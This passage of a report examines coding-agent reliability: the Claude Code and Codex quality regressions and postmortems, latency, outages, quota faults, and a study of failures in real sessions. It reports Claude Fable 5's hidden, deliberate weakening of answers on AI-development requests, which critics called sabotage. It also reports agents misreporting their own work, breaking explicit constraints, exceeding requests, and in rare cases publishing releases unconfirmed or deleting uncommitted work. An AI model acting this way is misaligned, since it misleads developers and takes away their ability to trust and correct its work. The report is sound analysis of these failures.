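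OpenAI tested many more explanations than it confirmed, and published the negative results too. Engineers reviewed more than 100 code changes to the interface between Codex and the model, and found only two extra newline characters around the list of tools, which made no difference to performance. Evaluations of every Codex version from 0.40 onwards, of the web search option and of two months of prompt changes showed no regression. These evaluations could have missed a problem, as Anthropic's did while requests were going to the wrong servers.

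Users were connecting more outside tools to Codex over time, but in OpenAI's evaluations it did better with minimal setups and short, focused conversations. A developer who added five tool servers in September and saw worse results in October could easily have blamed the model instead of the added tools.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next large wave of complaints concerned Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traced them to three changes in the harness. The model weights and the servers were not at fault, and developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API saw no drop in quality.

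**Lower default effort, March 4 to April 7.** In February, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with reasoning effort set to high. Some users found that the model reasoned for so long that the interface appeared to freeze, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium on March 4. Hallie (2026) explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that effort also governs how many files the agent reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before it returns to the user. An agent on medium effort may patch the first function that looks like the cause of a bug without opening the file that calls it.

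In Anthropic's own evaluations, medium effort gave slightly weaker results with much less delay on most tasks, and the company judged the trade worthwhile. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, posted on Hacker News as bcherny that a dialog box announced the change and let users opt out. Anthropic later added notices at startup and an effort selector, but most users stayed on medium, and many of them noticed the weaker work without connecting it to the setting. After more complaints, Anthropic restored high effort and set the newer Opus 4.7 higher still.

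**Discarded reasoning, March 26 to April 10.** A model normally writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the harness keeps that text in the conversation so that later turns include the reasons for earlier edits. Keeping it costs money when a user returns after a long break, because the server has cleared its stored computation and must process the whole conversation again. Anthropic planned to remove old reasoning once, on the first request after an hour of inactivity, and then continue as usual.

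The code removed the model's earlier reasoning on every request for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was in the middle of a tool call, even the reasoning for the current job disappeared. If a developer left the auth.ts job for a long lunch, the model's prompt would still contain the edits and the test output afterwards, but not the reason for leaving a certain function alone, so the agent might well try to fix that function an hour later. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and strange choices of tools. The bug probably also made them reach their usage limits sooner, since the server could reuse less of its earlier work.

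This change passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which a short automated test is unlikely to reproduce. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal accounts and affected message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers who tested the public version didn't see it. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

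Anthropic later reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. The reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code repositories, but missed it with Opus 4.6. That is encouraging, but the test covered only one known bug, and the postmortem doesn't include the reviewer's false alarm rate on harmless changes.

Opus 4.7 tends to produce long output, which helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. On April 16, for the model's release, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to about 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately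 withdrew the line on April 20.

A 3% drop on one evaluation among several could be noise, although the same result for two models makes that less likely. Removing the length limit had almost no downside, so Anthropic didn't need much certainty to do it. The case is better evidence of a gap in the earlier tests. Anthropic released the limit to every user because its first set of evaluations didn't include the one that showed the drop.

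The dates also explain why users disagreed. The effort change and the reasoning bug overlapped for less than two weeks and affected different sessions. Between April 10 and April 16, none of the three faults was active in the newest version. Fortune (2026) published its account of the backlash on April 14.

### Was Anthropic saving computing power?

Anthropic handled the complaints poorly at first. Stella Laurenzo, an executive at the chip company AMD, had posted an analysis of session logs on GitHub, and Cherny disputed its main conclusion there, according to VentureBeat. Cherny said the likely causes were two product changes, the change to medium effort and a February 9 switch to adaptive thinking, in which the model varies how much it reasons. The postmortem doesn't list adaptive thinking among the faults. Cherny's reply didn't mention the reasoning bug, which no outsider had identified.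 *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's early statements had implied that users were largely to blame, and that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had weakened Claude to save some. Anthropic denied that the effort change had anything to do with computing constraints, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). But the company acknowledged to Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours.

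Each of the three changes would have reduced the computation per task if it had worked as designed. Anthropic's stated reasons were shorter waits, lower costs for users resuming old sessions, and less output. Outsiders can't separate these motives from a wish to save computation, because the provider computes less whenever a user uses fewer tokens. In the postmortem, Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models. But it made the effort change intentionally, knowing that results would be slightly worse. The statement is true only if "degrade" excludes trade-offs that the company expects users to welcome.

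### GPT-5.5 in Codex, May 2026

OpenAI had a shorter episode a few weeks later. It began investigating reports of worse performance at 16:11 UTC on May 15, applied a fix a little over eight hours later, and declared full recovery just after midnight on May 17. These times come from Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a monitoring site's copy of the entry of the same name on OpenAI's status page.

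The only description of the cause comes from Sottiaux's posts on X, which Editor J quotes in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. Sottiaux wrote that the team had fixed "two issues that could explain this degradation" in Codex over roughly the previous 48 hours, and promised to reset usage limits. No postmortem followed, so it isn't clear whether the two issues were in the harness or the serving stack.

In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a reply on behalf of the company pointed users to a recent fix. One user, who knew of no new Codex release, asked whether the fix was on the servers, but got no answer in the thread. Others wrote that the trouble continued. One had Claude Opus 4.8 check GPT-5.5's work and took the many faults it found as confirmation of a decline. That test can't show a decline, because the user had no comparable check from before the supposed drop.

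### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately made Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, less effective for certain requests. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the model's 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. The passage described new limits on requests for "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but less effectively and with no sign to the user, whereas it visibly handed requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model.

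The system card listed three ways to apply the limits: modifying the prompt, adding "steering vectors" (numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it runs), or applying a small trained adjustment to the weights. All three leave the model's name unchanged. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer. The true share is probably lower, since companies that build language models are likely to be heavy users.

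A hidden limit is especially harmful to someone using a coding agent. In the earlier estimate in hours, it lowers the success rate $p$ and raises $e$, the share of failures that the developer's check misses, because nothing in the output shows that the answer was weakened. A team could spend days debugging a training system without knowing that the limit had weakened the model's work on it.

Anthropic defended the policy by arguing that other developers might use Claude to build equally risky systems without equal safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the company wanted to enforce the ban against the people most willing to break it. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science" and Dean Ball, a former White House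 adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Some critics were safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic.

By June 10 the company had reversed itself and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quoted its explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it to find its limits, while a hidden one can be narrower, ship sooner and flag fewer harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic now made flagged requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and a spokesperson warned that users might see more false alarms in the meantime. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), dated June 11, lists the replacement in its changelog but keeps the restriction itself, which Willison would have liked Anthropic to drop entirely.

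Anthropic's April statement that it never intentionally degrades its models came less than seven weeks before the release of Fable 5. The statement is consistent with the Fable 5 policy only if it is read narrowly, as covering across-the-board cuts to save money or capacity but not restrictions on particular uses. The September 2025 status entry is harder to read that way, because it ruled out intentional reductions due to "demand or other factors". Anthropic did disclose the policy, and critics learned about it from the company's own document, but it didn't tell users which answers would be weaker.

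Anthropic's later wording is more careful. In November 2026, during a dispute over alleged "sabotage", a spokesperson denied that the company weakens answers about AI research "at serving time", but said it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, to about the level of Opus 5.5 (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*). A limit set in training is the same on every request, so a team can measure it before adopting the model.

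### An unconfirmed claim from August 2026

On August 23, 2026, BriefTea's *Why Claude AI's 'high effort' now feels 'low'* (2026) reported a claim that Anthropic was running an A/B experiment, giving some users a changed version and comparing them with the rest. The claim was that the "high" effort setting behaved like the old "low" one for some users of Claude Code versions 2.1.236 and 2.1.237, and that the experiment did not include older versions or the model Opus 5. *Anthropic Quietly Moving the Goalposts Again* (claudenews, 2026) traced the claim to a single post on X and found it plausible, but criticized Anthropic only on the condition that the reports were accurate. Neither account includes measurements or a reply from Anthropic.

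The claim remains unproven. Anthropic does run experiments on some of its customers. Nolan reported that in April it showed about 2% of new subscribers a plan without Claude Code. An effort experiment is therefore possible, but this is not evidence that one took place. A developer could check the claim by running the same tasks many times at high effort, on one of the versions it names and on an older version, and comparing the number of reasoning tokens. If "high" had shrunk to the old "low", the difference should be large enough to show up in a modest number of runs.

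### Reading a wave of complaints

Users who complained about quality have often been right that something was wrong, but much less often right about the cause. In 2025 and 2026 they mostly suspected a secretly weakened model or a shortage of computing power, while the providers' investigations found routing errors, a compiler fault, a memory bug and a line in a prompt. Nobody outside the companies has checked those investigations, and no provider publishes a list of the complaint waves that turned out to be baseless, so it is impossible to calculate how often a wave of complaints signals a real fault.

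Some developers will have bad weeks by chance alone. Suppose 100,000 developers each give an agent 20 tasks a week, and each task independently has a 20% chance of failing. Each week, about 3,200 of them will see eight or more failures, at least twice the average, although the agent hasn't changed. If a few hundred of them posted about it, it would look like a widespread problem. But a small real drop is very hard for one developer to notice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 2,900 runs before the change and as many after it.

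Benchmark figures that circulate during a controversy need the same care. In April, the testing site BridgeBench reported that Claude's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. According to TechDefused, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the two tests used different sets of tasks, and that results on the shared tasks had moved only modestly. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These figures show almost no change between models, and they don't measure the Claude Code faults.

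A specific symptom is much stronger evidence of a drop in quality than a general impression. An answer that switches into Korean, or an agent that starts repeating itself after every long break, is hard to explain by chance, and it gives engineers a place to start investigating. Anthropic said that users who filed feedback or posted reproducible examples made its April fixes possible.

Developers can also narrow down which layer caused a drop by comparing different routes to the same model. In April the drop affected Claude Code but not the API, so a developer who ran the same tasks through a different harness would have found normal results. In August 2025 the corrupted tokens appeared on Anthropic's own service, but not for customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Outputs vary from run to run, so one good answer on another route is weak evidence. If an agent does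 worse on only one kind of subject, the cause is more likely to be a safeguard than a fault.

A provider's early denial deserves little weight. Both companies' internal data showed no problem at first, but both later found faults. The table gives the dates when each fault began, when the provider reversed or repaired it on its main service, and when it published a full account.

| Fault | Layer | Began | Fixed | Full account |
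|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted Claude requests | Serving stack | Aug 5, 2025 | Sept 4 | Sept 17 |
| Corrupted tokens | Serving stack | Aug 25, 2025 | Sept 2 | Sept 17 |
| Faulty token selection | Serving stack | Late Aug 2025 | Sept 4 to 12 | Sept 17 |
| Lower default effort | Harness | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | April 23 |
| Discarded reasoning | Harness | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | April 23 |
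| Limit on length | Harness | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | April 23 |
| Two issues in Codex | Not stated | About May 14, 2026 | May 16 | None |

In every case, the provider fixed the problem before publishing a full account of it, so a developer who waits for the postmortem before responding will wait longer than the problem lasts. For urgent work, going back to an earlier version of the harness or switching to another model for a few days is usually better than waiting.

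### What the providers changed

Anthropic's September 2025 measures focused on its servers, with evaluations on live systems and tests for unexpected characters in the output. They didn't prevent the faults of the following spring, which arose in Claude Code. After April, the company promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. OpenAI had already required its own employees to use the exact public version of its tool during the October investigation. Anthropic also committed to run a broad set of evaluations, for each model, on every change to the standing instructions. Any change that might trade away quality would go through a waiting period and reach users gradually. A new X account, @ClaudeDevs, would explain product decisions, and Anthropic used it two months later to give its reasons for the Fable 5 reversal.

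OpenAI kept a permanent team working on Codex's real-world performance and kept the feedback command that links a complaint to particular hardware. In May 2026, the fix came eight hours after the first status notice, which suggests that these measures helped. But one short episode is weak evidence, especially when the cause is unknown and may have been easy to find.

During a gradual release, when a change has reached only a tenth of users, those users may get worse results while everyone else tells them that nothing is wrong. Conflicting reports like these slowed Anthropic's investigations in 2025 and 2026. Gradual release helps only if engineers can see which version of each setting a complaining user had.

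## Slow responses and outages

An agent can finish correct work too late for it to be useful, and it can't work if it can't reach its model. During OpenAI's October 2025 investigation, some users complained that Codex took much longer than expected to finish a task. Tibo reported no clear overall regression in latency and said it had improved over time. Individual users could still have had slower runs, because the provider's servers account for only part of the time a task takes.

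### Where the minutes go

The duration of a run is the sum of the delays in its $n$ turns, plus any time the agent waits for a person:

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(q_i + f_i + \frac{o_i}{v_i} + t_i\right) + A$$

In turn $i$, the request waits in the provider's queue for $q_i$ seconds, and the server takes $f_i$ seconds to process the prompt and produce the first token. The model then writes $o_i$ tokens at $v_i$ tokens per second, and the tools take $t_i$ seconds. $A$ is the total wait for human approvals. A developer outside the provider can't measure $q_i$ and $f_i$ separately. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) uses the usual measure, "time to first token", which runs from sending the request to receiving the first token and so includes queueing and network delay.

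If each turn of an agent's run spends 1.5 seconds waiting for the first token, 10 seconds generating 600 tokens at 60 per second, and 5 seconds running tools, the turn takes 16.5 seconds and a 40-turn run takes 11 minutes. Halving the time to first token would save only 30 seconds, while doubling the number of tokens would lengthen the run to nearly 18 minutes.

Tail latency, the delay in the slowest few per cent of requests, matters more to an agent's user than to someone asking a chatbot one question, because an agent's run can take many turns. If 1% of turns stall, independently of one another, then $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or about a third, of 40-turn runs include at least one stall. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) tested vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running models on servers. In one condition, the median time to first token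 was 0.52 seconds and the 95th percentile was 12.5 seconds. If those delays were also independent, about 87% of 40-turn runs would include a wait of 12.5 seconds or more. A small gap between the median and the 95th percentile doesn't always mean short waits. With 8,192-token prompts and default settings, vLLM's 95th percentile was only 2.2 times its median, but the server was overloaded and the median wait was 63 seconds.

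*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of 4,265 real Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers, recorded between September 2025 and June 2026. The median run took 38 seconds, the average 4.3 minutes, and the slowest 1% at least 44 minutes. The model took 11.5 seconds per turn on average, the same as in the example above. Tool calls averaged 16.8 seconds, but their median was 0.1 seconds because most do something quick, such as reading a file. The 4% of calls that lasted longer than a minute accounted for 85% of tool time.

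Tools took about 60% of the time in these runs, but other studies found that the model took a larger share. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the model took most of the time in every workload it tested, and as much as 98% in one. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model in five of ten applications. The kind of work probably explains much of the difference, since Zhu and colleagues logged their own daily use, which may well include long experiments. They also computed Claude Code's tool time from the gap between a call and its result, which includes any time the developer took to click "approve".

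Codex's logs give a rough idea of that overhead. Of the 418 hours that Zhu and colleagues could time in detail, about 78 were not spent running the commands. The typical gap was 0.13 seconds, but it was 10 seconds or more in 1% of calls, and the researchers suspect approvals caused these longer gaps.

Agents that work in a fresh isolated environment also take time to start. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), which timed 144 tasks, starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, compared with 40–45% for the model. Running tests took 73% of the time spent on shell commands with one model and 45% with another. For a team with similar timings, speeding up the test suite or preparing containers in advance may save more time than using a faster model.

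### Why some turns are slower

Higher reasoning effort produces more tokens per turn and often more turns, so Anthropic briefly lowered Claude Code's default effort level in the spring of 2026.

Long conversations also slow the model down. In the *TraceLab* logs, Codex's median speed fell from about 43 tokens per second on prompts of 12,000 to 23,000 tokens to about 29 near 185,000. At the slower speed, a 600-token response would take 21 seconds instead of 14, which would add about four and a half minutes over 40 turns. Claude slowed less, from just over 50 tokens per second to 43 on prompts of around 740,000 tokens. Speeds varied widely at every prompt length, so length explains only part of the difference.

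*AgentPerfBench* (2026) measured about 355 input tokens for every output token in coding-agent work, compared with single-digit ratios for chat. On the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, the first token took 2.2 seconds to arrive for a coding agent's prompt and 0.27 seconds for a chat prompt.

While a run is active, caching avoids most of the work of reprocessing the prompt. Zhu and colleagues found that the servers reused earlier computation for 95.7% of prompt tokens. Cache misses, which delay the first token, began to appear after a five-minute pause, and after an hour almost every request missed. The median Claude turn reused about 126,000 tokens. At the list prices for Anthropic's Opus models at the time, reading those tokens from the cache cost about 6 cents, and rebuilding the cache cost about 79 cents.

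Load adds delays that the developer can't see. Chang and colleagues found that jobs sharing one component could differ 32-fold in duration, so a quick request can get stuck behind a slow one in a single queue. OpenAI's investigation found a better way to spread load between servers and an authentication weakness that could add 50 milliseconds to a request. That delay adds up to only two seconds over 40 turns, so it can't explain the complaints.

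The investigation also found runs in which the model retried a command with longer and longer timeouts. If a command hangs and the agent allows it one minute, then two, then four, the run loses seven minutes, and the last two attempts provide little new information. OpenAI had designed GPT-5-Codex to be persistent, which made these retries more likely.

Finally, agents do many things one at a time, as Lynch complained. In the logs, they made an average of 1.2 tool calls per turn. Requesting six files together rather than one per turn reduces the waits for the model from six to one.

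### The Codex slowdown that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's October investigation missed a fault that made some users' commands many times slower. Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, describes tracing it in January 2026. The fault worked like this:

1. On September 30, 2025, OpenAI merged a security measure into Codex's code, and the first release that contained it came out the next day. Before the main program started, the measure deleted environment variables whose names began with `LD_` or `DYLD_`. These variables list folders where the operating system should look for shared code libraries, and attackers can use them to load malicious code.
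2. Codex runs each command as a subprocess, a separate program that inherits the agent's environment. Every command therefore started without the variables.
3. On machines with graphics-card software or fast mathematics libraries in unusual folders, programs could no longer find them. Many switched to slower code instead of stopping with an error.

Fitch's test of a mathematics library took about 11 times as long with the fault, 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. Fitch also reports that work ran 100 to 300 times slower when it fell back from a graphics card to the main processor, but gives no timings for this.

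OpenAI had run evaluations on every Codex version from 0.40 onwards, and the fault first shipped in 0.43. The evaluations would have caught it only on a machine that needed the deleted variables. Codex also deleted the variables before any logging or profiling tool could start. A user would have seen a slow agent and could easily have blamed the model.

Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, with a way to reproduce it. OpenAI merged a fix the next day, after the fault had been in released versions for about 100 days. The fix removed the measure from the command-line program but kept it in a related component where it did less harm. Anyone who suspects a similar problem can run a command both in an ordinary terminal and through the agent, and compare the times.

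### Independent timings from November 2026

*Claude Code vs. Codex*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives independent timings for recent models. According to the company's *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, it gives each agent 322 tasks, three times each. The tasks include changing open-source projects, working in a terminal, and answering questions about a codebase. The company averages the three attempts at each task, then the tasks within each set, and then the three sets. The timings cover everything from model responses to shell commands, but the agents don't need anyone's approval to proceed. The index in the table is the agent's average score out of 100.

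| Reasoning effort | Fable 5.2 in Claude Code: minutes | Index | GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex: minutes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13.4 | 48 | 7.8 | 36 |
| Medium | 15.1 | 53 | 11.6 | 49 |
| High | 31.3 | 58 | 15.8 | 52 |
| Extra high | 53.3 | 58 | 16.5 | 53 |
| Maximum | about 130 | 56 | 25.1 | 53 |

In Artificial Analysis's main comparison, Fable 5.2 at extra high effort took 53 minutes per task and Astra at maximum effort took 25. Claude Code, running Fable, used 95 turns per task, and Codex, running Astra, used 51. Each turn took about 34 seconds in Claude Code and 30 in Codex, so most of the gap comes from the number of turns, and a faster server would close little of it.

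Effort settings above high took longer but barely raised scores on this index. A developer who moves Fable 5.2 from extra high to high would save 22 minutes per task with no loss in score. The saving may differ on other work, since these tasks are much longer than the typical run in the *TraceLab* logs. The figures are averages without percentiles, so they don't show how often a task takes three times as long as usual.

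### What an uptime percentage hides

Providers usually report availability as the percentage of time that a service was up. An uptime of 99.5% allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. On June 10, 2026, Anthropic's status page listed Claude Code's uptime over the previous 90 days as 99.02%, equivalent to about 21 hours of downtime. On August 26, the 90-day figure was 99.38%, or about 13 hours. The programming interface that other harnesses use had slightly higher uptime on both dates, at 99.17% and 99.46%.

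These percentages can hide big differences between customers. If nine customers in ten have no trouble and the tenth has 95% uptime, the average is still 99.5%, although the tenth loses 36 hours a month. OpenAI warns in its incident notices, including *Elevated errors on model gpt-5.5 in codex* (2026), that its availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so an individual customer's experience may differ. That incident, on April 24, lasted 50 minutes and affected a single model, so an average over all models would understate its effect on that model's users.

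The timing of an outage also matters. On November 13, 2026, Anthropic's incident log reported trouble logging in to Claude Code at 09:58 UTC, then degraded performance in Claude Code, the Claude website and the API at 13:09. Errors didn't return to normal levels until 15:33. The second period fell in the afternoon in Europe and at the start of the working day in New York. Some scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late, and others never ran.

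A status page can also be late to show a fault. On November 16, errors began at 07:32 UTC and the first notice came at 07:49. On November 8, Anthropic announced a 14-minute fault ten minutes after it began. In the first few minutes of an outage, a developer's own failed requests are better evidence than a page that still shows everything as operational.

OpenAI's Codex has had similar incidents. OpenAI's *Elevated Codex Error Rate* (2026) records about two hours of errors on January 27. IsAIDownNow's *OpenAI Codex problems on 4 December 2026* (2026) shows that on December 4, users began to get intermittent errors when starting or resuming tasks in Codex's cloud service. The monitoring service IncidentHub recorded no outage of the Codex API between late October and late November.

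Figures from outside trackers also need careful reading. StatusGator's *Claude Outage History* counts 96 Claude outages since January 2026, but it includes minor incidents. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 14 November 2026* (2026) lists a single incident of 115 hours, with Claude Code among the affected products. The incident began with a fault in Apple sign-in on the iPhone app, which mainly affected new accounts, and stayed open as unrelated problems followed. Anthropic's log up to November 17 shows only one fault affecting Claude Code in that period, lasting 73 minutes.

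### Usage limits that run out too soon

A user who has run out of quota can't use the agent, even if the status page shows no outage. Woolf (2026), in *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents*, explains that subscriptions to Claude Code and Codex typically have a five-hour limit, which spreads the load on the servers, and a weekly one. The weekly limit stops people from using a month's allowance in one day and then cancelling.

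Faults can use up these allowances even when the user does no extra work. In late June 2026, some Codex users reported that a single message had used their whole quota. OpenAI attributed some of the reports to fraud-prevention systems that had wrongly restricted certain accounts, and said the impact was limited. A few days later, according to *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026) on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, the company found that Codex had also run automatic code reviews too often, split jobs into unnecessary subtasks, repeated failed work in the background, and counted some usage under the wrong model. OpenAI reversed the changes and reset users' limits.

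Claude Code users had similar complaints that spring. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps* reported that Anthropic's Lydia Hallie first blamed tighter limits at peak hours and very long conversations. Hallie said the company had fixed some bugs but that none had caused incorrect billing. In its April postmortem, Anthropic said it believed the reports came from the bug that discarded the model's reasoning. Both statements can be true if the meter correctly counted the extra computation that the bug caused, but users would then have paid for computation they didn't cause.

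Users can't easily check whether their usage is metered correctly. *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* (Gupta, 2026) describes a November email in which OpenAI said it had been undercounting the usage from some requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. After the correction, users reached their limits sooner at the same price. The email contained no figures, so a subscriber whose quota suddenly shrank couldn't tell how much of the change came from the correction and how much from a new fault.

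According to Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History*, Anthropic wrongly paused some organizations on October 7 for reaching their spending limits, and Claude Code rejected their requests. This was an outage for those organizations, regardless of the overall uptime figure.

Providers often compensate users with a reset, which Woolf values at up to $25 on a $100 monthly plan. OpenAI reset Codex's weekly limits six times in two weeks in July 2026. A reset that arrives hours before the normal weekly one is worth almost nothing, and no reset recovers the working time lost when the agent stopped. OpenAI now offers some resets that users can save and apply when they need them, according to its help page. Users can also buy credits to continue past a limit, which *Beyond rate limits* (Cohen, 2026) presents as an alternative to a "hard stop".

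### Guarding against outages

A team's first defence against an outage is a second way to reach a model. Switching to another model from the same company may not be enough. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) shows that errors affected Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other Claude models at once. Anthropic had a fix in place within 20 minutes of its first notice, but the tracker didn't record normal service for another hour. Reaching Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google may help, because Anthropic's status page lists those routes separately, and its notices about the November 13 disruption didn't mention them.

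A second provider gives more protection. If two providers each had 99.4% uptime and failed independently, both would be down for less than two minutes in a 30-day month. Real failures are less independent, since users of a failed service move to the other and add to its load. The backup also has to be set up with working logins, permissions and project instructions, and tested on a few tasks, so that the team isn't debugging a new agent during an outage.

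Providers can automate the same switch on their side. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 severe incidents in model serving, recommends more automation and "intelligent failover" for rapid recovery.

Committing each finished step to version control often limits how much work an interruption destroys, because another agent or a person can continue from the last commit. Someone should check the files before resuming an interrupted run, since the agent may have stopped between two edits that only make sense together. Codex's practice of deleting a file and then recreating it was dangerous because an interruption between the two steps could leave the file missing.

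Unattended jobs need monitoring outside the agent. A nightly task that never starts produces no error message, so the team needs alerts for missing results as well as for errors. Limits on retries and total running time keep a hung command from running all night or using up the quota. For work with a deadline, it makes sense to keep some credits or a separate pay-as-you-go account in reserve.

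## Wrong or unwanted changes during a session

A run can finish quickly, with no error from the harness or the servers, and still produce the wrong result. The agent may have written faulty code, ignored an instruction, changed something outside the request, or reported work it hadn't done. Benchmarks mostly fail to detect the last three because they have fixed tasks and no developer to object.

### Looking for complaints in real sessions

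In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for such failures in 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. About 14,800 of the sessions came from files that developers had saved with the logging tool SpecStory and published alongside their code. The other 5,800 came from developers who let another tool, Entire.io, publish their terminal sessions. About 6,600 sessions used Claude Code and at least 3,200 used the editor Cursor, but some 9,100 logs don't record which agent was used.

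A log rarely shows directly that the agent's work was wrong, so the researchers counted an episode only if the developer later corrected the agent or objected to what it did. They judged the agent's work against what the developer had asked for or evidently meant. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, since a complaint may make sense only in light of an earlier instruction, and listed candidate episodes with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it removed the 46% of candidates that the quotations didn't support, often because the agent might have done the supposedly missing work outside the log. GPT-5.4 then labelled the remaining 16,118 episodes by symptoms, causes, damage and resolution.

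Two human experts checked 200 of the surviving episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. GPT-5.4's labels were less dependable. They matched labels that two researchers had agreed on 82% of the time on average, but only 72% for causes and 64% for the severity of damage.

The table gives the share of episodes with each symptom, for agents inside a code editor and agents in the terminal. The columns add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes have two or more symptoms.

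| Symptom | All | Editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread the request | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

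Broken constraints are the largest group. In one episode, a developer wanted a minimal database change to let one column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Other agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop.

When an agent misreads a request, it has usually made a plausible guess. One developer asked whether a page of memes could have pagination, and the agent added infinite scrolling, so the developer had to ask how to get to the next page. In 44% of misread requests, the developer had left out something important.

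The other symptoms also tend to be ordinary. One developer gave an agent a list of build errors, and the agent claimed that the files named in them didn't exist in the project. The next build produced errors in the same files. Another developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent changed the format of the slides, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

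### Causes and costs

Tang and colleagues attribute 36.5% of episodes, the largest share, to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. This category explains little, because they used it when no more specific cause fitted, and for a broken constraint it nearly restates the symptom. In another 26.9%, they couldn't determine the cause from the log. The more informative categories are smaller: ambiguous instructions (15.4%), acting before gathering enough information about the project (11.1%), expanding the scope (9.5%), losing earlier context (4.3%), and letting a default habit override the developer's explicit preference (2.4%).

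In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Terminal agents did more of their damage outside the code than editors did. Of the terminal episodes with damage, 31% affected the project's state, for instance through a commit to the wrong branch, and 8% affected outside systems, compared with 13% and 2% for editors.

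Only 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. For example, agents published a release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's version history and deleted uncommitted work. Eleven in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900. A team of ten developers who each ran five sessions a day would reach 1,900 sessions in less than eight weeks. That estimate is very rough because there were so few episodes and the severity labels are unreliable, but it suggests that a busy team should plan for such an event.

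Only 9.3% of episodes had a log that showed how the problem ended. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself. The 3.0% figure doesn't show that agents rarely catch their own mistakes, because the data exclude any mistake that an agent noticed and repaired before the developer pushed back.

Failures also clustered. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had a 52% chance of containing another, compared with 34% after a session with none. If those rates held steady, about two in five sessions would contain an episode. The clustering may come from the agent, a difficult codebase, or a developer who complains readily.

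### Fewer complaints, but a different mix

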